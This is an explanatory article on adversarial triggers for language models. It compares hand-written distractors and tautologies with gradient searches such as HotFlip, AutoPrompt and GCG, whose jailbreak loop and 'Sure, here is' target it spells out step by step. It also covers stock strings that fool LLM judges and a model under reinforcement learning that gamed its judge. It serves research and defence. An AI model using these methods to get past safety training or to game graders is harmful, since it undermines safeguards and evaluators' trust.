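# Why adversarial triggers for language models are often tied to one task or model: gradient search, hand-written rules and reinforcement learning compared

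## What an adversarial trigger is and what it means for one to transfer

An adversarial trigger is a short piece of text that makes a language model answer wrongly, or drop a safeguard, when added to an input. Many triggers look like gibberish and consist of a few words or word fragments with no evident connection to the surrounding text, yet one trigger can spoil a model's output on many unrelated inputs. Researchers study triggers partly as a security problem, since anyone can copy and paste one, and partly to find out what a model's answers depend on.

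Most published triggers come from gradient search, which uses a model's derivatives to choose the words, or from hand-written rules. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) describes such triggers as "brittle and often tied to a single task or model". As a remedy, it proposes reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its guesses in response to a score. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "brittle" and "transfer" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses.

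### Language models as classifiers and as chatbots

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, then uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The prompt is the text that a user or program supplies. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute how a small change in an embedding would change the output, while an attacker with black-box access has only the outputs.

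Such a model can serve as a classifier with no extra training. A program puts a film review in the prompt, ends with a phrase like "The answer is:", and compares the probabilities of the possible label words. Each label has several written forms, or label surfaces ("positive", "Positive", "positive."), so the program does better to add them up. If $S(y)$ is the set of surfaces for label $y$, the prediction for input $x$ is

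$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{s\in S(y)}p(s\mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives those three forms of "positive" probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and gives the same forms of "negative" 0.35, 0.03 and 0.02. The sums are 0.45 and 0.40, so the prediction is "positive". A program that checked only the lower-case words would predict "negative". A trigger could therefore look effective just by moving probability from one spelling of a word to another.

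Developers train chat models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they wrap every conversation in a template of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. These templates vary by model family. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) needed six of them to test 13 open chat models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. An attacker usually tries to make a chat model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, which is called a jailbreak.

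### What counts as a trigger

The definition goes back to Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. A universal trigger, in their sense, is a sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. Written out, the attacker looks for the trigger $t$ that solves

$$\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[L(\tilde{y},\,f(t;x))\right]$$

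where $D$ is the supply of inputs, $f$ the model, $\tilde{y}$ the answer the attacker wants and $L$ the loss, which is low when the model gives that answer. In one of their experiments, three words placed in front of film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

The expectation over $D$ makes the trigger universal. Without it, the attacker is editing one input and has no reason to expect the same edit to work on another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) makes this distinction for chat models, where a suffix (a trigger placed at the end) for a single request is less useful than one that works for many. That paper introduced GCG, the gradient search behind most of the chat-model results. The distinction is less clear in practice. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the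 Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG on one request at a time and found suffixes that failed on their own request but succeeded on others.

Adversarial triggers exploit a model that nobody has tampered with. People often also use "trigger" for the phrase that activates a backdoor, but an attacker plants that phrase by tampering with the model's training.

Prompt injection is more closely related. The attacker hides a readable instruction in a web page or document, and a model that processes the page may carry it out. Because the instruction works through its meaning, it is not surprising if it works on several models, but it is harder to explain why a string of gibberish would. Prompt injection can also use triggers, as in *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains suffixes for this purpose. Some triggers are natural-sounding text, and *Universal Adversarial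 Triggers* (2026) looks for these because simple filters can catch gibberish.

### Three kinds of transfer

A trigger transfers when it works on an input, task or model that was not used to find it. Transfer to a new input, task or model is only weak evidence that the trigger will transfer to the other two.

Transfer to new inputs is the least demanding test. For example, the attacker searches for a trigger using one batch of film reviews, then tests it on reviews held back from the search, keeping the model and task the same. Meade and colleagues ran this kind of test on chat models, searching with 25 harmful instructions and testing on 25 others, as well as on instructions from other collections.

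When a trigger is moved to a new task, the attacker's original aim may no longer make sense. For example, a trigger made to push a sentiment classifier towards "negative" has no such label to target in paraphrase detection, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The test then usually becomes whether the trigger causes errors of any kind. A new task nearly always brings new data too, so it takes some care to separate a change of task from a change of data. *FlipJev* (2026), which attacks a model that answers set questions about documents, includes both cases. A suffix moved between its nine datasets is tested on a new question and new documents, while a suffix moved between two further benchmarks is tested on new data with the same four questions.

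When a trigger is tested on a new model, the model used to find it is the source model and the new model is the target model. Wallace and colleagues reported transfer between models trained on the same dataset, but left triggers that work across datasets or tasks to future work.

Studies often change several of these things together. *Learning to Inject* trained its suffixes on GPT-5-nano, then tested them on a mixture of new tasks with other models, including GPT-4o-mini. With the attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 37.5% of users' own tasks, down from 75.0%. That drop could come from the new tasks, the new model or both.

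The word "universal" adds to the confusion because papers use it in different senses. Wallace and colleagues meant "works on any input". Meade and colleagues, whose title denies that triggers are universal, meant "works on any model". Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel-Softmax Relaxation*, apply it to suffixes that lower accuracy across both tasks and models. These claims don't conflict, because a trigger can work on nearly every input to one model and on no other model. It is clearest to use "universal" only for triggers that work across inputs.

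### Two senses of brittleness

People call a trigger brittle when it fails to transfer, but also when a small edit to the trigger or to the format of the prompt around it stops it from working on the same task and model. Meade and colleagues cite earlier work by Robey and colleagues, who found many attacks so sensitive to changes in individual characters that they built a defence on this sensitivity.

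A change that weakens a trigger on the model it was built for can make it work better on another model. Wallace and colleagues attacked reading-comprehension models, which answer a question by picking out a span of a paragraph, with triggers that contained a planted answer. Shuffling a trigger's tokens gave a low success rate on average, though the best shuffle came close to the original. Moving the trigger from the start of the paragraph to the end did little harm in many cases, and for "why" questions it raised the success rate from 31.6% to 37.4%. Removing any single token always lowered the success rate on the source model. On one of the target models, however, removing well-chosen tokens raised the success rate for "where" questions from 30.7% to 51.3%. Wallace and colleagues took this as a sign that the search had overfitted.

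Changing the model also tends to change the prompt format, since each model family has its own template. A trigger may therefore fail on a new chat model because of the model itself or because of the template markers around the text. *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (2024) addresses this problem by testing suffixes that raise the marks a model gives to essays. It tried them on new essay problems and new prompt templates, and tried one of them on other models.

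### How to score an attack

The simplest measure for a classifier is the change in accuracy, which is its accuracy with the trigger minus its accuracy without it. This change depends on the model's original accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward*, the small model TinyLlama got 50% on two-way sentiment classification before any attack, so a trigger that reduced it to random guessing would not have changed its accuracy. Accuracy also changes only when a prediction flips, so the paper adds calibrated cross-entropy, the model's loss on the correct label given the input minus its loss on that label with no input.

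The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its aim. ASR alone can overstate a trigger's effect, because some models give harmful responses even without one. Meade and colleagues therefore report ΔASR, the rate with the trigger minus the rate without it. One model they tested, Koala-7B, gave harmful responses to 32% of the instructions in the AdvBench collection with no trigger. If a trigger raised that to 40%, the ASR would be 40% but the ΔASR would be only 8 percentage points. Meade and colleagues also set negative ΔASR values to zero, so a trigger that made a model refuse more often would count as having no effect.

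Researchers still have to decide which responses count as successes. A simple way is to search each response for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and count it as a success if it contains none. The list that Meade and colleagues reproduce from earlier work also includes the bare word "illegal". This test counts a string of random symbols as a jailbreak, and it counts full instructions as a refusal if the response then remarks that the act is illegal. The alternative is a judge, a second model that labels each response as harmful or harmless. A decent judge should get both of those cases right, but it can still miss problems. Meade and colleagues, who used a judge called Llama-Guard, note that they didn't check whether harmful responses were relevant to the request.

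Even an accurate judge can mislead, if its mistakes lean one way for one model and the other way for another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work this out. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Then the ASR will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

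In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. Ball and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people 98.65% of the time, which leaves much less room for this sort of error.

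Triggers may be especially prone to being scored as successful when they fail. Gibberish in the prompt can produce rambling, made-up responses, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake some of these for compliance. A search method could therefore score higher just because it produces stranger strings.

### One trigger, two tasks, three models

In an invented example, an attacker uses film reviews to search for a trigger that makes Model A answer "negative". The attacker then tests the trigger on 200 new reviews, half of them positive, and on 200 sentence pairs for paraphrase detection, and repeats both tests on Models B and C. Each table cell shows accuracy without the trigger, accuracy with it, and the change in percentage points.

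| Task | Model A (source) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90 → 50 (−40) | 88 → 86 (−2) | 84 → 85 (+1) |
| Paraphrase | 80 → 79 (−1) | 77 → 75 (−2) | 72 → 74 (+2) |

With the trigger, Model A answers "negative" to every review, so it gets all 100 positive reviews wrong and all 100 negative ones right. Without the trigger, it already called 10 of the positive reviews negative. The ASR on positive reviews is therefore 100%, the ΔASR is 90 points and accuracy falls by 40 points. All three figures describe the same result. In the other five cells, the net change is negligible, at most four answers out of 200. The trigger is universal over inputs but does not transfer to any other task or model.

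Reporting only the best cell makes the trigger look like a severe attack, with a 40-point drop, while averaging all six cells makes it look mild, at −7 points. The average is arguably more misleading, because a trigger that took 7 points off every cell would have the same average but, unlike this one, would transfer. Any measure of transfer should leave out the source cell, which brings the average to −0.4.

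An average can hide large differences in how well triggers transfer. *FlipJev* tested its suffixes on 72 pairings of one dataset with a different one. The suffixes flipped the model's answer on 18% of documents on average, but in 11 of the pairings they flipped it on at least half of the documents.

The choice between best and average arises again when an attacker runs the search more than once. Meade and colleagues ran GCG three times on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On the instructions used in the search, the best of the three triggers had an ASR of 84.6%, and the mean was 50.0%. The corresponding figures on new instructions were 59.7% and 38.0%.

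The attack success rate (ASR) also rises when the attacker can ask for several responses and keep the worst. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which a rival method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the rival had 392 tries per request and GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, with no trigger, and counted a success if any of 50 highly randomised responses complied. The ASR was 83%.

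## Triggers written by hand or by rule

The simplest way to get a trigger is to write one. Someone guesses what a model relies on, then writes a fixed string, a template with slots, or a search-and-replace rule that exploits it across many inputs. The trigger has to leave the correct answer unchanged, because otherwise a changed prediction might not be a mistake.

### Distractor sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) guessed that reading-comprehension models look for a sentence that shares words with the question, whether or not it answers the question. They tested this on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their method, AddSent, appends to the paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

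AddSent starts from a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list, here "Central Park". About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fix the grammar and remove sentences that contradict the true answer. This leaves up to five versions, and AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the most damaging. A variant called AddOneSent picks a version at random, without testing any on the model.

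Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Across 16 published models, AddSent cut the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. For the four models they studied most closely, in 96.6% of the new errors the model answered with a span from the added sentence, which fits the original guess. Human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent.

AddSent generates a separate sentence for each question and reuses only the template, so it does not produce a universal trigger in the sense of Wallace and colleagues.

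### Readable sentences against searched word strings

Jia and Liang also built AddAny, which searches for ten words, grammatical or not, that make the model answer incorrectly. It starts from random common words. At each position in turn, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, then keeps whichever word lowers the model's expected F1 the most. The search uses the model's probabilities but not its gradients, and can take thousands of queries per question.

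They then tested whether text made for one model would fool another, using Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single network and as an ensemble. Each cell below gives the F1 score with AddSent, then with AddAny. A lower score means a more effective attack.

| Text made for | Match-LSTM single | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF single | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no added text) | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
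| Match-LSTM single | 27.3 / 7.6 | 33.4 / 54.1 | 40.3 / 57.1 | 39.1 / 60.9 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 31.6 / 44.9 | 29.4 / 11.7 | 40.2 / 50.4 | 38.7 / 54.8 |
| BiDAF single | 32.7 / 58.4 | 34.8 / 60.5 | 34.3 / 4.8 | 37.4 / 46.4 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 32.7 / 48.8 | 34.2 / 51.1 | 38.3 / 25.0 | 34.2 / 2.7 |

AddAny is the much stronger attack on the source model, where it lowers the average F1 to 6.7, compared with 31.3 for AddSent. But AddSent is stronger across the twelve pairs of different source and target models, with an average F1 of 36.1, compared with 51.0 for AddAny. AddSent keeps about 89% of its effect when transferred to another model, while AddAny keeps about 36%.

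The readable text did transfer better, but readability may not be the reason. AddAny also searched far harder on its source model than AddSent, which chose among at most five sentences, and a harder search has more opportunity to overfit. AddOneSent, which does no search, brought the same four models down to an average score of 43.4. Most of AddSent's effect across models therefore comes from the template, and choosing the sentence that hurts the model most adds a little. Separating the two explanations would require searching equally hard for readable sentences and for gibberish.

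### Tautologies

AddSent doesn't suit every task. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither ("neutral"). Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* that a distractor sentence could change the correct label, so they added tautologies instead. For example, "A woman is playing a cello" implies "A woman is playing an instrument", and it still does if the second sentence ends with "and one equals one". Adding a tautology doesn't change the label of contradictory or neutral pairs either.

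"Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference" bases three of its tests on an analysis of 100 sentence pairs that a leading model got wrong. It attributes 29% of the errors to the number of words the two sentences shared, 13% to negation words such as "not", and 3% to a premise much longer than the hypothesis. To test these causes in turn, it adds a short tautology to the hypothesis, a tautology containing "not" to the hypothesis, and the short tautology five times to the premise. The added words are the same for every pair, so these are hand-written universal triggers.

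The leading model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2% with the short tautology, 39.5% with the negated one and 48.2% with the repeated one. Guessing would give about 33%. People who labelled altered pairs agreed with the original label 91% of the time for the short tautology and 85% for the repeated one.

The negated tautology worked by making models wrongly answer "neutral" more often, which Naik and colleagues attribute to the extra words making the two sentences look less alike. They had expected "not" to push models towards "contradiction", but wrong "contradiction" answers did not increase.

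### Replacement rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for edits that change a model's answer without changing the meaning of the input. Most of these edits change existing words instead of adding new ones, so most aren't triggers in the strict sense, but a single rule still applies to many inputs. A program proposes the rules and people vet them. The program paraphrases an input by translating it into another language and back, and keeps paraphrases that change the model's answer. It turns each difference between a paraphrase and the original into a candidate rule, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. It then drops rules that too often change the meaning, and selects a small set that covers many inputs.

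Most of the rules make trivial edits. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2% of a visual question-answering model's correct answers, probably because the training questions used American spelling. Doubling the question mark flipped 3% of a reading-comprehension model's correct answers. Each of these effects is much smaller than those of distractors or tautologies, but four such rules together flipped more than 10% of the first model's correct answers.

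### Why rules might generalise poorly

The case against rules is that each one targets a weakness of a single task format, its author considers few candidate triggers, and a defender can train a model against a known template.

The text of a rule depends on the task's format. AddSent needs a question and a paragraph, and a tautology needs a statement to attach to. The underlying weakness can be broader, since distractors and tautologies both exploit a model's reliance on shared words. Ribeiro and colleagues' program also found similar rules for different tasks. Contracting "What is" to "What's" flipped 2% of correct answers about paragraphs, and a slightly broader contraction rule flipped 3.3% of correct answers about images. But the program searched on each model separately, so these results are evidence that the models share a weakness, not that a rule transferred between them.

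In a direct comparison, people found weaker rules than a program did. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to write up to ten meaning-preserving rules per task, and immediately showed them how many mistakes each rule caused. Their rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers about images and 3.3% of correct sentiment predictions. The program's rules, counting only those the same people accepted, flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, respectively. The participants also spent less time checking the program's rules than writing their own.

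People did about as well as the program when they attacked one input at a time. Crowdworkers with ten attempts found a meaning-preserving edit that fooled the image model in 34% of cases, against 36% for the program, and the two were also nearly level on sentiment. People found it harder to spot a pattern that would work across many inputs. All these tests used the model on which the rules had been found, so they don't show that hand-written rules transfer any worse to other models. The experts also had only about 15 minutes per task and could make only edits that kept the meaning, which excludes attacks like AddSent.

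### Whether plain text crosses models

One argument for hand-written rules is that an author who never looks inside a model can't overfit to it. Jia and Liang developed their method on four models and then tested it on twelve held-out models. AddOneSent lowered the F1 of all twelve by 20 to 34 points.

The tautologies also worked on newer models than the ones they were written for. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) tested them on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which use the newer Transformer design. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.3% with the short tautology and to 59.0% with the negated one, but only to 87.5% with the repeated tautology on the premise. One copy of the short tautology on the hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but with further copies it climbed nearly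 back to normal. The negated tautology mostly made BERT and XLNet mistake entailments for neutral pairs, while RoBERTa mostly made the opposite mistake. An attacker could therefore reuse the text on these models to cause errors, but could not count on it to produce a particular wrong answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement on more recent models in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tested language models used as judges, which read a question, a reference answer and a submitted answer, and decide whether the two answers match. They replaced the submitted answer with one of ten fixed strings, such as a blank space, a colon or a stock phrase that introduces a solution, all of which a judge should reject. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the strings 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4%, OpenAI's o1 0.9% and Claude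 4 0.7%. The strings therefore work across model families, but much more often on some models than on others.

These strings replace the answer rather than being added to it as suffixes, and they exploit a weakness specific to judging. They were based partly on observation. Zhao and colleagues noticed the weakness when a model being trained with reinforcement learning began producing only short opening phrases, because its judge kept rewarding them.

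Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, report a weaker effect on mathematics. They had GPT-4o alter problems until DeepSeek V3 got them wrong, then chose three readable sentences that could follow any problem, including some trivia about cats. They tried these on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model from the same developer. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the sentences and 4.5% when a problem counted as wrong if any of the three caused an error. If 1.5% is the rate for a single try, three independent tries would give about 4.4% by chance, so the extra tries alone could explain nearly all of the increase. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. The 1.0, meaning no effect, appears to be for the sentence about cats, although the paper's abstract says that sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

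Irrelevant text also had little effect in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), which added foreign-language distractors to questions for five models. On the multiple-choice benchmark TruthfulQA, no single-sentence distractor caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy, but a long Chinese distractor lowered the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.2-3B by 10 points. According to the paper, accuracy is an unreliable signal here because foreign text can shift the probabilities of the answer letters by chance.

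Researchers now also use language models to write triggers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) prompts one to write a long distractor for each problem that must not change the correct answer. Without a fixed template, this method loses the advantage of a text that anyone can reuse as is.

### Training against a known template

Defenders can train against a published template, but the protection may be narrow. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on AddSent examples, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the familiar fake answers. Similarly, when Naik and colleagues retrained a simple model on the negated tautology, it scored 68.9% on that tautology but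 49.0% on a new one about colours.

More varied training examples give broader protection. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) placed the distractors at random positions and drew the fake answers from a much larger pool. When tested with moved distractors and new fake answers, their model scored 77.1, while the same model trained on plain AddSent scored 46.9. Zhao and colleagues trained judges on 20,000 opening sentences that were labelled as wrong answers and did not match any of the ten test strings. The retrained judges rejected the test strings almost every time, though the larger one still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time on one benchmark.

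An attacker who writes rules by hand can get around a narrow defence in seconds by rewording the rule, but this is harder if the defender has trained on many variants. Training against perturbations found by gradients is a poor substitute for training on those variants. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that it added little robustness to AddSent beyond a general gain in accuracy, and *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reported a gain of about 5% in F1.

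## How gradient search finds a trigger

A gradient search can compare millions of possible edits to a trigger at every step, while a person writing rules by hand can try only a few rules. The search can do this because one calculation through the model gives a rough estimate of how much each edit would change the loss. The estimate is often wrong, so most versions of the search also test some of the edits before choosing one.

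### Why ordinary gradient descent does not work on text

Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps. A program computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the input, and changes every number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This suits attacks on image classifiers, because a pixel that becomes slightly brighter is still a valid pixel. Text can't be changed this gradually, because each position in a trigger holds one token and can only be changed by swapping in a different one.

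The loss has a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, because it changes smoothly as the numbers in the embedding change. But a small step away from one token's embedding almost always ends at a point that belongs to no token, so an attacker cannot type it into a prompt. Wallace and colleagues tried taking the step and then moving to the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly than the method they settled on.

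Trying every suffix isn't feasible either. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, allows roughly $10^{102}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing one token of an existing suffix gives about 2.6 million options, and scoring each one exactly would require running the model on it.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The gradient is still useful, because it gives a prediction of what a whole swap would do. Let $e$ be the embedding of the token now at some position, $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $\nabla_e L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$. Then

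$$L(e')-L(e)\approx(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the slope at the old embedding holds all the way to the new one. The dot product multiplies the change in each coordinate by the slope in that coordinate and adds up the results. A forward pass runs the model to get the loss, and a backward pass then gives the gradient at every trigger position at once. After that, each candidate requires only one dot product. In the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, estimating the effect of every word in the vocabulary took less computation than one forward pass.

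Some papers take the gradient with respect to the embedding, and others with respect to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TAO-Attack* that the two versions rank candidates identically. The embedding is the sum of all the vocabulary's embeddings weighted by the one-hot vector, so by the chain rule the slope for token $v$ is $e_v\cdot\nabla_e L$. This differs from the estimate above only by $e\cdot\nabla_e L$, which is the same for every candidate.

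The approximation is good for tiny changes, but swapping a token can be a large one. In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the loss is $g\cdot e+2\lVert e\rVert^2$ with $g=(1,-2)$, and the current token's embedding is $(0,0)$. The squared term has zero gradient there, so the total gradient is $g$. The attacker can choose between two replacements, A and B.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | Effect of the squared term | True change |
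|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 1) | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.9 | +0.58 | −0.32 |

For A, the estimate is $1\times(-1)+(-2)\times 1=-3$, but the squared term adds $2\times(1+1)=4$, so the swap raises the loss by 1. The estimate still ranks A far above B, which lowers the loss. The squared term represents the curvature of a real model's loss, which a first-order estimate leaves out. Doubling the length of a swap in a given direction doubles the estimated reduction in loss but quadruples the increase from curvature, so long swaps are the most likely to do worse than estimated.

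Xu and colleagues point to a related weakness. Because the dot product grows with the length of the swap, a long swap in a poor direction can outrank a shorter one that points more directly downhill. They propose giving priority to direction over length. That would not help in this example because A is also better aligned, at about 18 degrees from steepest descent compared with 42 degrees for B. A shorter step towards A would lower the loss, but no token lies at that point.

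### HotFlip

In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues used the estimate to attack a classifier that processes news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. They tried to raise the loss on the correct topic for one story at a time. For every position and every letter of the alphabet, they subtracted the slope for the old letter from the slope for the new one, then made the swap with the largest estimated increase in loss. The classifier put one story under World with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made it choose Science and Technology with 95% confidence.

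One swap is often not enough, so HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best partly edited versions of the story. It recomputes the gradient after each edit and scores a series of edits by adding up their estimated changes in loss. With a beam of width $b$ and at most $r$ edits, this takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible swap would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

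HotFlip never tests competing swaps against each other, yet it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories when it could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It did so even when a success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. It did much worse on film reviews when it had to swap whole words without changing the meaning. One or two such swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. A trigger avoids most of these constraints because it is added to the text and leaves the original wording unchanged, so the search can use almost any token.

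### Universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Wallace and colleagues changed HotFlip in two ways to find a trigger that works on many inputs. They replaced the loss on one input with the average loss over a batch, such as a set of positive film reviews, and chose the trigger to lower the loss on a wrong answer they had picked. They also stopped relying only on HotFlip's gradient-based estimate of the loss.

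Their search starts from a trigger that repeats the word "the". It computes the gradient averaged over the batch and, for each position, shortlists the tokens with the best estimated loss, for example the top 20. Going from left to right, it puts each shortlisted token into the trigger, computes the true loss on the batch, and keeps the best few versions, for example five. It then repeats this with new batches. On sentiment classification, keeping several versions of the trigger made little or no difference, but testing more candidates for each position improved the results greatly. Wallace and colleagues also barred words that express sentiment, because the search could otherwise have returned "amazing" as a trigger for positive predictions.

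They also found that searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses, and concluded that many effective triggers exist. The search returns whichever one it reaches. If only some of these triggers work on other models, the loss on the source model does not directly show which ones.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same method for a harmless purpose, to find out what models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in missing words, had learned about a task before being trained for it. The researchers placed a few trigger tokens and a blank after each film review, then searched for the trigger that made the correct label most probable in the blank. They calculated each label's probability by adding up the probabilities of several words that stood for it.

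AutoPrompt works on one trigger position at a time. It uses the gradient on one batch of examples to shortlist the 10 to 100 most promising tokens, then tries each on a separate batch and keeps the one that makes the correct labels most probable. After each round it measures the trigger on a third set of examples, and it finally returns the trigger that did best on that set. Choosing on new examples reduces the risk that the trigger works only on the batch used to compute the gradient. With the resulting trigger, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%.

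The best trigger for RoBERTa was a string of unrelated words, even though it was meant to make the model more accurate. A search tends to produce gibberish when its objective doesn't reward readable text, so gibberish is not a sign of an attack.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG applies this approach to chat models. For a harmful request, there is no single correct answer to aim for, so *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* aims for the opening of a compliant response, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If $y^*$ is that opening, $x$ the request and $t$ the suffix, the loss is

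$$L(t)=-\log p(y^*\mid x,t)$$

The search targets a reply that opens by agreeing, on the assumption that a model that starts this way will probably continue. The opening also restates the request, because a suffix could make "Sure" alone likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The same search works on classifiers, with the label as the target. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used it to make models give wrong answers on tasks such as spam detection.

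In the original chat-model experiments, each round of GCG had four steps:

1. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient at all 20 positions of the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, and run the model on each resulting suffix to get its true loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest true loss.

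The search ran for 500 rounds, so it tested about 256,000 suffixes. Attacks on classifiers often use smaller settings. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) used 10-token suffixes and tested 128 swaps per round.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 3. AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions. This small change had a large effect. In one experiment, both methods tried to make a model output exact strings and tested the same number of suffixes. GCG succeeded for 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

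### How testing makes up for a poor estimate

In the two-token example, a search that relied only on the estimate would choose A and raise the loss by 1. GCG would shortlist both tokens. If it then tested both, it would find that A changes the loss by +1 and B by −0.32, and it would choose B. The estimate therefore doesn't have to rank B first, as long as B makes the shortlist.

The repair depends on testing enough candidates. GCG as published always moves to the best swap it has tested, without comparing it to the current suffix, so if it tested A but not B, it would still choose A and raise the loss. Testing hundreds of swaps makes this less likely. If only 1% of the swaps on the shortlist lowered the loss, a random sample of 512 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

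Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, note that if the gradient were accurate, the search could choose a single token without testing alternatives. They looked for the source of the error inside the model. Each block of a language model adds something new to its input and also passes the input on unchanged through a skip connection. They found that the gradients through these two routes mostly pointed in conflicting directions. When they halved the gradient through the added part, the share of suffixes that made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce the exact target opening rose from 54% to 72%. When they reduced the gradient through the skip connection instead, the share fell to zero. The raw gradient is therefore imprecise, but it contains information that the search needs.

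Testing also takes most of the computation. According to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), finding the candidates takes one forward and one backward pass, while testing them takes 512 forward passes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) saves computation on the backward pass by predicting the gradient instead. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the method still uses the true loss to choose a swap. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) dropped the gradient and tested random swaps. With an equal budget, their basic search came close to GCG's success rate on Llama 2.

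### Relaxing the choice of token

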